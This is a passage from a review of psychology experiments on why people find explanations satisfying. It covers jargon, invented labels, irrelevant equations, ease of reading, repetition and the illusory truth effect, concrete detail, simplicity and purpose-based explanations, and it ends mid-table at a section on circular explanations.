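The people who wrote explanations also predicted how good another person would find them. Before writing, they expected better ratings for topics where the explanation they had read contained jargon. After writing, they lowered their predictions for those topics and raised them for the others. The explanations of 374 people passed a quality check, and only 22% of those written after reading jargon contained any.

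In the last experiment, 421 new participants rated these explanations. Cruz and Lombrozo had predicted that writers who had read jargon would overestimate how good their explanations were, but writers underestimated them in every condition. In an analysis they hadn't planned, the researchers then checked whether writers who predicted higher ratings also received higher ones.

| What the writers had read and written | Correlation of prediction with rating, before writing | After writing |
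|---|---|---|
| Read no jargon | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Read jargon but left it out | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Read jargon and used it | 0.16 | 0.21 |

Before writing, people who went on to leave out the jargon could not reliably predict which of their explanations would do well. Their correlation of 0.06 isn't significantly lower than 0.15 or 0.16 by a standard test, although Cruz and Lombrozo call this group uniquely poor at judging themselves. The evidence that writing helped is stronger, since the increase from 0.06 to 0.16 was significant, but even the highest correlation in the table is weak.

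Before writing, people who later left out the jargon predicted ratings that were, on average, 0.79 points higher than for topics they had read about in plain words. The ratings they received were only 0.14 points higher, which could be due to chance. Explanations that kept the jargon were rated 0.92 points higher. Technical terms may therefore still impress readers when one layperson repeats them to another, although the people who kept the jargon may also have written better explanations in other ways.

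Cruz and Lombrozo don't think being satisfied with jargon is necessarily irrational, because a reader may treat a technical term as a placeholder for something experts know. In the first three experiments, jargon also made people more inclined to ask an expert before deciding whether the explanation was true. The risk of being misled is greater for readers who have no expert to ask, or who don't bother. How readers act on such explanations is unknown, since Cruz and Lombrozo collected ratings, not decisions. They used only three topics in the first three experiments and five in the later ones, so the effects may differ for other topics.

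### Names that explain nothing

In a 1673 play, Molière mocked doctors by having a student say that opium makes people sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", a power to cause sleep. This answer only names the effect. Giffin, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo (2017), in *The explanatory effect of a label*, tested whether such names make explanations more satisfying. In one of their stories, a man called Randy takes a valuable painting from his office after a colleague jokingly tells him to. Some participants read that Randy did this because he has a tendency to imitate others and obey commands. Others read that he did it because he has "Depathapy", a name the researchers had invented for the same tendency.

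In each of three experiments, 160 people read one story apiece. The wording became more causal from one experiment to the next.

| Wording | Average satisfaction with the name | Without the name |
|---|---|---|
| A tendency | 4.40 | 3.40 |
| A condition defined by a tendency | 4.39 | 3.58 |
| A condition that causes a tendency | 4.08 | 3.74 |

The name raised satisfaction by one point in the first experiment, or about half a standard deviation. It also led people to put less blame on Randy and the characters in the other stories. Giffin and colleagues argue that a name makes people infer a hidden cause. In support, they report that the name had no significant effect in the third experiment, where both versions mentioned a cause. But the published averages for that experiment don't match the published tests. According to the tests, the effect of the name was significantly smaller than in the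 second experiment, and causal wording made the unnamed version significantly more satisfying. The averages in the table are too close together to produce either result, so one set of figures is probably wrong.

A replication found the same effect but did not support the proposed cause. Aslanov, Sudorgina and Kotov (2022), in *The Explanatory Effect of a Label*, gave translated versions of the stories to 314 Russians, most of them students. The name again made the explanations more satisfying, but people who saw it were no more likely to believe that everyone with the tendency shared a common cause. In a second experiment, 133 students read a story and answered questions about it a week later. Those who had seen the name tended to forget it and used words such as "disease" or "kleptomania" instead. The researchers suggest that the name leads readers to think of the behavior as an illness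 and apply what they already know about illnesses.

Labels also improve ratings of explanations when they are real words. Aslanov and Guerra (2023), in *Tautological formal explanations*, compared three answers to questions such as why alcohol promotes cancer. One was openly circular ("it is a substance that promotes cancer"), one hid the circularity in a label ("it is a carcinogen"), and one gave a reason ("its products damage DNA"). They analyzed ratings from 48 students in Chile and 48 in Russia.

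| Average satisfaction | Openly circular | Label | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 3.2 | 4.1 | 5.5 |
| Russia | 2.7 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

The label made a circular answer more acceptable in both countries, but students still preferred a real explanation. Aslanov and Guerra found no sign that the label mainly impressed people who don't know that "carcinogen" means something that causes cancer, although one would expect it to. But they calculated that their experiments had only about a 10% chance of detecting a difference of the size they observed.

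### Labels that other people use

A label may also satisfy people because they assume that others understand it. *Explaining without Information* summarizes experiments that Hemmatian and Sloman published in full in 2018. People gave lower ratings to explanations containing a label that the community didn't commonly use, even when the label only named the thing to be explained. This was still true when a group of experts had coined the label. Most participants in the last two experiments could not report that common use had affected their judgments.

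*What Gives a Diagnostic Label Value?* (Hemmatian, Chan and Sloman, 2020) extended the work to medical diagnoses. In one story, a psychiatrist asks two colleagues why a patient has unfounded worries about parasites, and one answers that the patient has "perreptophobia". Participants learned either that mental health experts already used this name or that the two colleagues had just made it up. Both groups also learned that nothing else was known about the condition. The 361 participants thought the diagnosis answered the question better when they learned that experts already used the name.

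In another experiment, with 360 people, some participants learned that the symptoms occurred together only by accident. They still gave higher ratings to a commonly used name, and the name made them more likely to believe that the symptoms had a common cause. It is hard to explain this as a reasonable guess that somebody knew more, because the stories ruled that out. Hemmatian and colleagues suggest that people credit commonly used names out of habit, even when the names carry no information, because such names usually are informative.

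Mental health professionals generally gave uninformative diagnoses low ratings, but also preferred the commonly used ones. Their preference disappeared when the researchers drew attention to the difference between the two kinds of name, but laypeople's did not. In *Label Entrenchment Heuristic in Political Communities*, Molnar and Sloman found a similar effect in politics. In four experiments, American partisans rated circular explanations as more informative when a political community used the label than when no community did.

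### A meaningless equation

Mathematics may impress people for the same reasons as jargon. Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, recruited 200 Americans online who reported having a postgraduate degree and experience reading research. They read the abstracts of two published papers, one about food sharing among islanders in the Torres Strait and one about how a criminal record affects the chance of getting a job. Eriksson added a sentence from an unrelated paper about reaction times to one of the abstracts, chosen at random. The sentence presented an equation as a mathematical model of "sequential effects". Participants rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100.

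| Field of degree | Participants | Average advantage of the abstract with the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science or technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities or social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 |

The average advantage of 4.7 points is about a fifth of a standard deviation. It was significant among people with degrees in the humanities and social sciences and in the "other" group, but not among those with degrees in medicine or in mathematics, science or technology. Experience of reading research didn't protect people, since the equation influenced those who had read over 100 reports at least as much as those who had read 10 to 100. Training in mathematics may plausibly protect people, but Eriksson didn't test participants' mathematical skill, and people who choose different degrees also differ in other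 ways.

There doesn't seem to be a published direct replication, and the experiment used only one equation and two abstracts. Some readers may have given credit for the extra work of developing a model rather than for the equation. A third version that mentioned the model but left out the equation would help to separate the two.

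## Experiments that vary ease of reading, repetition and detail

Technical terms can make an explanation more satisfying even though they make a text harder to read. In many other experiments, people favored whatever was easier to read. Psychologists use the term processing fluency for how easy it feels to read or think about something. *Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2021) lists some of its sources, including the contrast between text and background, the font, the clarity of a recording and the familiarity of a speaker's accent.

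People often notice that a text feels easy to read but not why. A coherent argument is easier to follow than an incoherent one, as *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* points out, so ease is sometimes evidence of quality. But the same argument also feels easier in clear print or on a second reading. A reader who can't tell these causes apart may take the ease as a sign that the text is true, or that she has understood it.

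Most experiments on fluency have tested only whether people are more likely to judge a statement true when it is easier to process. The statements are short, such as "Osorno is in Chile", and don't explain anything, so the results may not carry over to ratings of how satisfying an explanation is.

### Print contrast, rhyme and fonts

Reber and Schwarz (1999) tested print contrast in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*. They showed 229 students 32 statements that placed a city in a country. Some statements appeared in blue or red, which stand out against a white screen, and others in less visible colors such as yellow. Students judged the less visible statements true about as often as expected by chance, and the more visible ones significantly more often. The effect was small (*d* ≈ 0.13).

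In *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) varied color contrast in two online studies. People read the high-contrast statements faster, so the contrast did make reading easier, but they did not judge those statements to be truer. After combining their results with earlier ones, Aktepe and Heck concluded that the effect of ease of reading on judgments of truth may be less robust than researchers had thought.

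Rhyme may also make a sentence easier to process. Matthew McGlone and Jessica Tofighbakhsh collected 30 unfamiliar rhyming aphorisms and replaced the last word of each with a synonym that didn't rhyme. According to The American Scholar's *If It Talks Like the Truth*, "Caution and measure will win you treasure" became "Caution and measure will win you riches". In *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)* (2000), they report that people judged the rhyming versions to be more accurate descriptions of human behavior. The difference shrank when the researchers told people to separate an aphorism's poetic qualities from its meaning. But changing a word can alter more than the rhyme. In another pair, "alcohol reveals" became "alcohol unmasks", which is less natural and may mean something slightly different.

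There is little sign that hard-to-read text makes people reason more carefully, even if easy text makes them less critical. In 2007 Adam Alter, Daniel Oppenheimer and others reported an experiment in which 40 students did better on puzzles with tempting wrong answers when the font was hard to read. In 2015 Andrew Meyer and colleagues combined this experiment with 16 attempts to replicate it and found no effect on the number of puzzles people solved, though the difficult fonts slowed people down slightly.

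### Repetition

The evidence is much stronger for repetition. In a typical experiment, people read a list of statements, then see some of them again among new ones and rate how true each is. They tend to rate the repeated statements as truer, a tendency psychologists call the illusory truth effect.

Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. They found signs that studies with weak results had gone unpublished, and corrected for this. The table shows how much repetition raised truth ratings on average, in standard deviations.

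| Studies or conditions | Average effect of repetition (*g*) |
|---|---|
| All studies | 0.37 |
| Trivia and similar statements | 0.41 |
| News headlines | 0.17 |
| People did an unrelated task at the first reading | 0.42 |
| People judged truth at the first reading | 0.10 |
| The first reading included a sign that the statement was false | −0.18 |

The effect of repetition did not differ significantly between true statements (0.46) and false ones (0.33). Repetition therefore seems to increase people's tendency to accept statements in general more than it changes their ability to tell true from false. *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect* (2026), which analyzed both answers and response times, also reports that repetition biased people toward answering "true".

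In Ye and colleagues' analysis, general warnings that some statements were false made no clear difference to the illusory-truth effect, but having people judge whether each statement was true when they first read it greatly reduced the effect. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025) found no effect for claims about products when people had focused on accuracy (*The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*).

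The illusory truth effect also appears in registered reports, which journals review before the researchers collect data. In *The Trajectory of Truth*, Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021) analyzed truth ratings from 567 people and found the effect immediately and after a day, a week and a month. In *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, Bowes and Fazio (2026) tested 296 Americans with false trivia and conspiracy theories that people found equally plausible. On a six-point scale, repetition raised average truth ratings from 2.80 to 2.95 for the trivia (*d* = 0.26) and from 2.83 to 2.91 for the conspiracy theories (*d* = 0.18). People still rated most of these statements as more likely false than true.

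Further repetitions seem to matter less than the first. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, Hassan and Barber (2021) showed people trivia statements up to 27 times. People rated statements as truer the more often they saw them, but the largest increase came the second time they saw a statement.

In *Introducing the Truth Effect Database (TED)*, Lesche and Stump (2026) pooled the original data from 59 studies with 12,249 participants. In experiments with true-or-false answers, their estimates imply that a typical person would call a typical new statement true about 51% of the time and a repeated one about 66% of the time. On rating scales, repetition raised the average truth rating by 8% of the scale's length. This effect varied between people, with a standard deviation of 10% of the scale's length. If it is normally distributed, about one person in five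 is unaffected or rates repeated statements as less true.

People also take content into account. Pfänder and Altay's meta-analysis, *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (2025), found that people rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations. This difference is more than six times the average effect of repeating a headline, although the two figures come from different sets of studies.

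### When ease is a valid cue

In 2010 Reber and Christian Unkelbach argued that people can be justified in treating ease as a sign of truth, provided they come across more true statements than false ones. Suppose a woman has read 100 claims about health, 80 of them true, and a claim feels easy to read only if she has read it before. A claim that feels easy then has an 80% chance of being true. If only 40 of the claims were true, the chance would be 40%. The feeling also has to distinguish familiar claims from unfamiliar ones. If 80% of the claims she hasn't read are also true, a claim that feels easy is no more likely to be true than one that doesn't.

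In experiments on the illusory truth effect, researchers choose which statements to repeat without regard to whether they are true, so repetition is not evidence that a statement is true. A participant who trusts a statement because it was repeated is making a mistake in the laboratory, but may be following a habit that works elsewhere.

*The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* uses a formal model to defend the habit of believing repeated statements more. In the model, the habit makes a person's beliefs more accurate if the source usually tells the truth but sometimes makes errors. This makes sense if the errors are random slips, because a source is unlikely to make the same slip twice. It makes less sense if the source repeats an error because of a mistaken belief, or if several sources copy the same error. In those cases repetition adds little evidence, like the agreement of the guru's followers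 in Goldman's example.

People can partly unlearn the habit of treating ease of processing as a sign of truth. *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition* describes two experiments in which people learned to associate ease with falsehood. This was harder when the ease came from repetition than from color contrast, and what people learned from color contrast did not carry over to repetition. Someone who has learned to distrust claims that are easy to read may therefore still be influenced by repetition.

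### Concrete and irrelevant detail

Some philosophers argue that a good explanation should leave out details that made no difference to whether the event happened. If a steep slope caused a landslide, for example, it may not matter that the slope was exactly 37 degrees.

In *Concreteness and abstraction in everyday explanation* (2017), Bechlivanidis, Lagnado and colleagues tested how laypeople rate explanations that differ in detail. They invented newspaper reports about a landslide and a poor strawberry harvest, and 61 people read each report and rated three explanations of the event. For the landslide, the abstract explanation described a "steep" slope and "sparse" vegetation. The concrete one gave the angle of the slope and the percentage of the hill covered by vegetation (13%). The third added irrelevant facts to the concrete version, such as that the vegetation was inedible and the hill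 was five miles north of a festival site.

People preferred the concrete explanation to the abstract one by about half a standard deviation for both events (*d* = 0.47 and 0.53). They rated the version with irrelevant facts about as highly as the concrete one, even though they said the irrelevant facts had little to do with the event when asked about each fact separately. Readers in the neuroscience experiments might have assumed that a sentence about the brain was relevant, but these readers could tell that the facts were irrelevant and still did not rate the explanation lower for including them.

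In four further experiments, people rated pairs of short explanations for 12 events on a slider from "poor" to "excellent".

| Comparison | Participants | Average ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete or abstract | 60 | 77.1 or 67.3 |
| Concrete, without or with an irrelevant detail (first set of events) | 61 | 76.2 or 69.7 |
| Concrete, without or with an irrelevant detail (second set of events) | 44 | 74.7 or 73.7 (not significant) |
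| Concrete but obscure, or abstract | 36 | 68.2 or 82.5 |

People penalized irrelevant detail in the first set of events. One explanation was that a driver crashed after eight shots of vodka and three glasses of gin and tonic, and people liked it less when it included the detail that he drank them at Joe's bar. In the second set, irrelevant details made no overall difference. So laypeople sometimes notice irrelevant detail and mark an explanation down for it.

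Concrete detail seems to help an explanation only when readers can tell from it why the event happened. People preferred an explanation that attributed a warehouse fire to a "highly flammable" material over one that attributed it to "ethyl chloride". They also preferred an explanation that described the level of carbon dioxide as "very high" over one that gave it as "3,000 ppm".

Repetition might explain part of the preference for concrete explanations, because the concrete explanations repeated the exact figures that participants had just read, while the abstract ones reworded them. But repetition can't be a strong influence if participants still preferred the abstract explanations when the concrete terms were obscure. Bechlivanidis and colleagues suggest instead that details help people imagine what happened, or make the author seem knowledgeable or truthful. The details in these experiments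 did not come from a more basic science, so part of the appeal of neuroscience may be a general liking for detail, in addition to the small preference for longer explanations that Weisberg and colleagues found.

### False explanations that match everyday experience

An explanation can also feel right because it fits what a person has already seen. In physics, a force changes an object's motion, and a bicycle stops soon after the rider stops pedaling because friction slows it down. Someone who has seen this happen may naturally think that a moving object needs a force to keep it going, or that it carries a store of force that runs out.

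Kulgemeyer and Wittwer (2022), in *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, made two videos of just over two minutes each. One explained force correctly, and the other taught two misconceptions. The videos had the same narrator, visual design and main example, a golf ball that rolls to a stop, and their scripts were about equally easy to read. The researchers randomly assigned 149 German students to watch one of the videos. The students were training to be elementary school teachers, and most had taken no physics in their last three years of school.

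The students took the same test before and after the video. Each test produced two scores from 0 to 1, one for correct ideas and one for misconceptions. The students also rated how strongly they agreed, from 1 (most strongly) to 5 (least strongly), that the video was correct and easy to understand, that they now understood force, and that they didn't need to learn more about it.

| Average score | Correct video | Video with misconceptions |
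|---|---|---|
| Correct ideas, before and after | 0.45, then 0.63 | 0.48, then 0.50 |
| Misconceptions, before and after | 0.33, then 0.35 | 0.34, then 0.65 |
| Belief that they understood (lower means stronger) | 1.71 | 1.66 |

The students who had learned the wrong ideas were about as satisfied with the video and their own understanding as those who had learned the right ones. The reported standard deviations make a true difference of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. Kulgemeyer and Wittwer had expected the misconceptions to give students a stronger belief that they understood.

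The experiment doesn't show that the match with everyday experience was the cause, because it didn't include, for comparison, a video with an error that contradicts everyday experience. The students also rated their understanding only after the video, so it's unclear how much either video increased it. And they may have trusted both videos because they saw them in a university study. But viewers also seem to like such videos on YouTube, where no university vouches for them. Kulgemeyer and Wittwer describe a German video containing the claim that a car "has got a lot of force". By June 2021 it had 7,441 likes and 153 dislikes.

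### Long words and jargon

Long words seem to count against an author when they serve no purpose. Oppenheimer tested this in a 2006 paper, "Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity". In one experiment, he replaced words in graduate school application essays with longer synonyms from a thesaurus. Students found the new versions harder to understand and were less willing to admit the applicants. Some of the replacements may have been awkward or wrong, which would also count against an applicant. But in another experiment, which used two published translations of Descartes, readers of the simpler translation thought the author more intelligent.

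Cruz and Lombrozo, by contrast, found that jargon made authors seem more expert. The results may differ because a technical term can seem to fill a gap in the explanation, whereas a long synonym for an ordinary word adds nothing to what the text says.

Jargon can therefore lower ratings by making a text harder to follow and raise them by suggesting a deeper explanation. A circular explanation contains little to follow, so the second effect can outweigh the first. "Ethyl chloride" probably did badly because it replaced the words that explained why the warehouse burned.

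This account fits the results, but none of these experiments varied reading difficulty and apparent depth separately. Researchers could do so by inventing technical terms that seem equally scientific but differ in how easy they are to read. If the two influences are separate, the easier terms should make circular explanations even more satisfying than the harder terms do.

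## Experiments on simple, broad and purpose-based explanations

A sentence about irrelevant brain scans adds nothing to an explanation. Other features are part of what the explanation claims, such as how many causes it names, how many facts it covers and whether it gives a purpose. Readers can often notice these features without knowing the subject. But philosophers and scientists value simplicity and breadth too, so a layperson who prefers a simple or broad explanation isn't necessarily making a mistake. Researchers can test whether the preference for simplicity leads people astray by setting up cases in which the simpler explanation is less likely to be true.

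### One disease or two

Suppose a patient has sore joints and a rash. Disease A always causes both symptoms, disease B always causes only sore joints, and disease C always causes only a rash. Nothing else causes either symptom. In this invented example, 1% of people have disease A, 20% have B and 20% have C, and people with B are no more or less likely than others to have C. The share of people with both B and C is therefore:

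0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04, or 4%

Having both B and C is four times as likely as having A, although A is the simpler explanation. If B and C were as rare as A, only 0.01% of people would have both, and A would be 100 times as likely. Preferring a single cause is a good rule when the possible causes are independent and about equally rare, but it can fail when the separate causes are common.

In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, Lombrozo (2007) gave students problems of this kind about aliens with invented diseases, so that they couldn't rely on medical knowledge. When students didn't know how common the diseases were, 96% said a single disease was the most satisfying explanation. This choice is reasonable if they assumed all the diseases were similarly rare.

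In the next experiment, 144 students also read how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease. They could use these figures to work out how often two diseases would occur together. The table shows five of the eight conditions, each with 18 students.

| Odds of one disease against two | Students who chose one disease |
|---|---|
| 15 to 1 | 94% |
| 9 to 10 | 89% |
| 2 to 3 | 61% |
| 1 to 2 | 67% |
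| 1 to 10 | 39% |

Someone who always picked the likelier explanation would choose one disease only in the first row. Lombrozo used a less strict standard, on which an explanation with a one-in-three chance of being true should attract a third of the students. By that standard, students as a group took account of the figures, but acted as if a single disease had been about four times as likely to begin with (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 6):

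odds people act on = 4 × odds from the figures

In the example of the sore joints and the rash, the odds of one disease against two are 1 to 4. Multiplying by 4 makes them even, so about half of people would still be expected to choose the single disease. However, the factor was only about 2 when another 108 students learned how common the diseases were by looking at pictures of individual aliens.

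Much of the preference for a single disease seems to come from uncertainty about how often two diseases occur together. When Lombrozo gave students that number, at odds of 2 to 3, only 17% chose the single disease. Asking for the "most likely" explanation instead of the most satisfying one had less effect, and 46% still chose the single disease. Poor arithmetic can't fully explain the preference, because 69% of the students in the main experiment solved a similar math problem afterward. They seem to have applied a sensible rule without checking whether it suited the figures they were given.

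### Children and adults

Bonawitz and Lombrozo, in *Occam's Rattle* (2012), turned the problem into a game for preschool children. A blue chip switched on a toy's light and fan, a red chip only the light, and a green chip only the fan. Participants knew how many chips of each color were in a bag. The experimenter pretended to knock the bag over by accident, the light and fan came on, and participants said what they thought had fallen into the toy. Each condition included 16 children and 16 adults.

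| Odds of blue against red and green | Children: blue | Children: red and green | Adults: blue | Adults: red and green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 8 | 1 | 6 | 10 |
| 1 to 2 | 10 | 3 | 2 | 14 |
| 1 to 4 | 6 | 9 | 3 | 13 |
| 1 to 6 | 5 | 10 | 1 | 15 |

The children favored a single blue chip when the odds were even, but more of them chose the red and green chips as that combination became more likely. Probability alone could account for the adults' answers. Bonawitz and Lombrozo suggest that the adults could estimate the odds from the number of chips, and that people rely on simplicity mainly when they have no better basis for judging.

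The table's odds for the simple explanation include every outcome with a blue chip, such as blue and red together. If "a blue chip" means one blue chip and nothing else, it was only a third as likely as red and green even in the first row. On that reading, the adults who answered "red and green" were right in every condition. Eight of the 64 children named a blue chip together with another, unnecessary one, so the children's preference was not purely for the fewest causes.

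Having to explain something may strengthen the preference for simpler explanations. Walker, Bonawitz and Lombrozo (2017), in *Effects of explaining on children's preference for simpler hypotheses*, showed 180 children two sick carrots whose sickness could have had one common cause or two separate ones. Five-year-olds relied more on the common cause when asked why the carrots were sick than when asked only whether they were sick. The question made no difference to four- or six-year-olds.

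### Fewer causes or fewer unexplained causes

In these experiments, the simpler explanation named fewer causes and also left fewer causes unexplained. Pacer and Lombrozo, in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* (2017), separated these two kinds of simplicity. Suppose a man is tired because of insomnia and is losing weight because of a poor appetite. Depression may have caused both the insomnia and the poor appetite, or they may have arisen separately. Including depression in the explanation raises the number of causes from two to three but lowers the number of unexplained causes from two to one.

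When people chose between two explanations for an alien's symptoms, 83% preferred the one with more causes but fewer unexplained ones. Another group chose between an explanation in which a disease arose by itself and a longer one in which an earlier disease caused it. Both explanations left one cause unexplained, and people had no clear preference, with 44% choosing the longer one. People therefore don't seem to dislike extra causes as such.

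That analysis included only 36 people, who may have thought that two diseases were unlikely to occur together without a common cause. To test this, Pacer and Lombrozo showed 291 people how often each combination of diseases occurred in a sample of 120 aliens. People still chose the common cause more often than the frequencies warranted, except when the frequencies already favored it. About half of the people recruited for these experiments failed the comprehension checks, so the results come from fairly careful readers.

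Choosing a simple explanation also seems to change what people remember of the evidence. In Lombrozo's experiment with pictures, students who chose a single disease when it was unlikely tended to overestimate how common it was. They may have chosen it because they misremembered the evidence. To test this, Pacer and Lombrozo had some people choose an explanation before recalling the frequencies and others afterward. When the frequencies didn't favor the common cause, people who chose it overestimated the evidence for it more if they had chosen before recalling the frequencies.

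In a final experiment, people liked the common cause more when it reliably produced the other diseases. Pacer and Lombrozo suggest that such explanations are useful for predicting and changing what happens. For example, if depression causes both insomnia and a poor appetite, treating the depression may relieve both. This usefulness would be a reason to value the explanation, but not evidence that it is true of a particular patient.

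### Complexity as a sign of fit

A simple explanation may fail to account for some of the evidence. Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation*, give the example of a plane crash. The cause may be a failed landing system, with a probability of 1 in 1,000, or failures of both the wings and the engine. If those two failures are independent and each has a probability of 1 in 1,000, they occur together once in a million cases. The simple explanation is therefore 1,000 times as likely at first. But suppose black smoke came out of the engine before the crash. If the crash and the smoke together have a probability of 1 in 10,000 given a failed landing system, and are certain given the two other failures, Bayes' rule gives:

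odds of simple against complex = 1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10

The complex explanation is now ten times as likely, because it fits the evidence so much better.

People rarely have such figures. Johnson and colleagues propose that people treat simplicity as a sign that an explanation was probable to begin with, and complexity as a sign that it fits the evidence. They tested this by asking 71 people about invented diseases of elves and other creatures. One group thought that a randomly chosen elf was more likely to have one particular disease than to have two others at once (*d* = 1.23). The other group thought that an elf with the two diseases was more likely to develop both symptoms than an elf with the single disease (*d* = 0.60).

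If this is right, people should like simple explanations less when it is uncertain how well each one fits. On a scale from −5 to 5, the preference for a single disease averaged 3.8 when diseases always caused their symptoms, and between 2.5 and 3.0 when they did so only sometimes. The preference was also weaker for social events, such as good teamwork in a volleyball team, than for physical ones. Johnson and colleagues point out that people expect social events to have more causes. On average, people still preferred the simple explanation for social events.

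Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022), in *Simplicity as a Cue to Probability*, found that people don't always treat complexity as a sign of fit. Their 233 participants thought that a single disease would produce both symptoms 81% of the time, compared with 66% for two diseases, which is the opposite of Johnson and colleagues' result. In a further study, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo reproduced both results and traced the difference partly to wording that affected whether the symptoms seemed to occur independently.

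Vrantsidis and Lombrozo then gave another 233 people figures for how common each explanation was and how often it led to the symptoms. The table shows how much higher people rated the simple explanation on a 100-point scale, after the researchers adjusted for these figures or for people's own estimates of them.

| Rating | People estimated the figures | People received the figures |
|---|---|---|
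| Probability | 28 points | 13 points |
| Satisfaction | 28 points | 24 points |

Giving people the figures halved the advantage of simple explanations when they judged how probable an explanation was, but made no clear difference when they judged how satisfying it was. Simple explanations may be satisfying partly because they are easier to think about or remember.

The preference for simplicity also depends on how the causes combine. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* (2019), a study of 544 adults, reports that participants strongly preferred one cause over two when explaining two independent effects. The preference was modest when two causes had to act together to produce one effect, and it reversed under another arrangement. This may help explain why people rate real explanations higher when they are more complex.

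### Breadth and unverified predictions

An explanation is broader if it accounts for more facts. Lombrozo's 2016 review describes an experiment about a woman called Cheryl, who has nausea, weight gain and fatigue. People strongly preferred pregnancy, which explains all three symptoms, to a stomach virus, which explains only the nausea. This preference is sensible because the other two symptoms are further evidence of pregnancy.

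In another study in the review, people thought a disease was a better explanation if it accounted for three symptoms instead of one, even when they already knew the patient had the disease. Explaining more symptoms couldn't make the disease more likely in that case. But preferring an explanation that answers more questions isn't a mistake, as long as one doesn't take its breadth as further evidence that it is true.

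Looking for a broad explanation can help or hinder learning. In one set of experiments, people studied eight drawings of two kinds of imaginary creature. A rule based on body shape classified six of the eight correctly, and a rule based on the shape of the feet classified all eight. People who tried to explain why each creature belonged to its group were more likely to discover the rule about feet. But when no rule covered every example, people who tried to explain the examples learned more slowly and made more errors. They seem to have kept looking for a broad pattern that didn't exist.

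People value breadth less when it comes from untested predictions. Suppose disease V always causes abnormal levels of one substance in the blood, and disease P always causes abnormal levels of that substance and a second one. A test finds abnormal levels of the first substance, but the result for the second hasn't arrived. If the diseases are equally common, they are equally likely, because both predict the only result so far. Yet across several studies, people tended to choose V, which makes no prediction about the missing result.

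One proposal, with some experimental support, is that people guess the missing result. Because abnormal levels are rare, people assume that the second substance is normal and count this against P. This is an error if the diseases are equally common, because it treats a guess as a test result. Outside the laboratory, the habit could make people favor explanations that make fewer predictions, even though those that make more are easier to test.

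### Credibility and statistical evidence

People also judge an explanation by whether it fits what they already believe. *Determinants of Judgments of Explanatory Power* (Colombo, Bucher and Sprenger, 2017) reports five experiments that tested this. Participants read short reports of invented studies and rated how far they agreed that a hypothesis explained the results. Some hypotheses were credible, for example that anabolic steroids make people stronger, and others were not, for example that eating pizza makes people immune to flu.

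The researchers also varied whether the reports used causal wording, how many people had taken part in the study, and how statistically relevant the hypothesis was to the result. A hypothesis is statistically relevant if the result is more likely when the hypothesis is true. Penicillin, for instance, helps explain why a patient recovered within a week only if patients recover more often with it than without it. Philosophers have proposed measures of how much a hypothesis H explains a fact E, including this one:

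explanatory power = [P(H given E) − P(H given not E)] / [P(H given E) + P(H given not E)]

Suppose 45 of 50 patients recover with penicillin and 20 of 50 recover without it. Of the 65 who recovered, 69% took penicillin, compared with 14% of the 35 who didn't recover. One measure puts the explanatory power of penicillin at (0.69 − 0.14) / (0.69 + 0.14), or about 0.66. The maximum is 1, and a drug that made no difference would score 0. According to Lombrozo's review, this measure matched people's judgments in a simple probability problem better than the alternative measures did.

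Colombo and colleagues found that a hypothesis's credibility strongly affected how explanatory people rated it. Ratings of credible hypotheses also depended on the size of the study and the strength of the statistical link, both of which are good reasons to rate an explanation higher. Journalists often use causal wording without justification, but saying that one thing "causes" another rather than "is associated with" it did not affect the ratings of credible hypotheses.

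Giving less credit to an implausible hypothesis is usually reasonable. If people who eat pizza catch flu less often, the cause may be chance or some other difference between them and everyone else. But readers can misjudge what is credible, as did the students who accepted a false account of force. People may also trust their sense of credibility more than statistics. In earlier experiments by the same researchers, numerical information about how common a hypothesis was did not affect judgments of how well it explained the facts. The 2017 experiments used only four hypotheses, so other differences between the hypotheses may have contributed to the effect of credibility.

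### Purpose-based explanations

Some explanations give a purpose instead of an earlier cause. Most people accept "We have hearts because they pump blood", because pumping blood helped our ancestors survive and pass on their hearts, but not "The sun makes light so that plants can photosynthesize", because the needs of plants had no part in making the sun shine.

Adults who have time to think seem to follow this distinction. In 2006 Lombrozo and Susan Carey reported that people accepted a purpose-based explanation only when the function had helped bring about the thing being explained. Many also required that it had done so through a general, predictable process. Lombrozo and Carey proposed that people value explanations containing information they can use in other situations, an idea that Pacer and Lombrozo later applied to simplicity.

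Young children accept purpose-based explanations much more widely than adults do, and readily say that mountains are for climbing and clouds are for producing rain. Experiments by the psychologist Deborah Kelemen and others show that adults also accept more of these explanations when they have to answer quickly, for example that the sun makes light so that plants can photosynthesize. Trained scientists accept fewer than other adults, but they too accept more under time pressure.

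In Kelemen and colleagues' 2013 study of physical scientists, accuracy on control statements stayed high under time pressure. The errors therefore seem to be specific to purpose-based explanations, rather than the result of a general tendency to say yes (acceptance bias). Some researchers think that purpose-based explanation is a default that scientific education suppresses but doesn't replace. Others think that people treat a good match between a thing and what it does as evidence that it exists for that purpose. This rule of thumb works well for can openers and hearts, but it fails for sunlight, which suits plants only because they evolved to use it.

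## How children and adults detect circular and uninformative explanations

A person has to know something about the sun and plants to see what is wrong with saying that the sun shines so that plants can photosynthesize. But people can find the fault in a circular explanation without knowing the subject. Here are two answers to the question of why arctic hares have white fur.

| Circular | Non-circular |
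|---|---|
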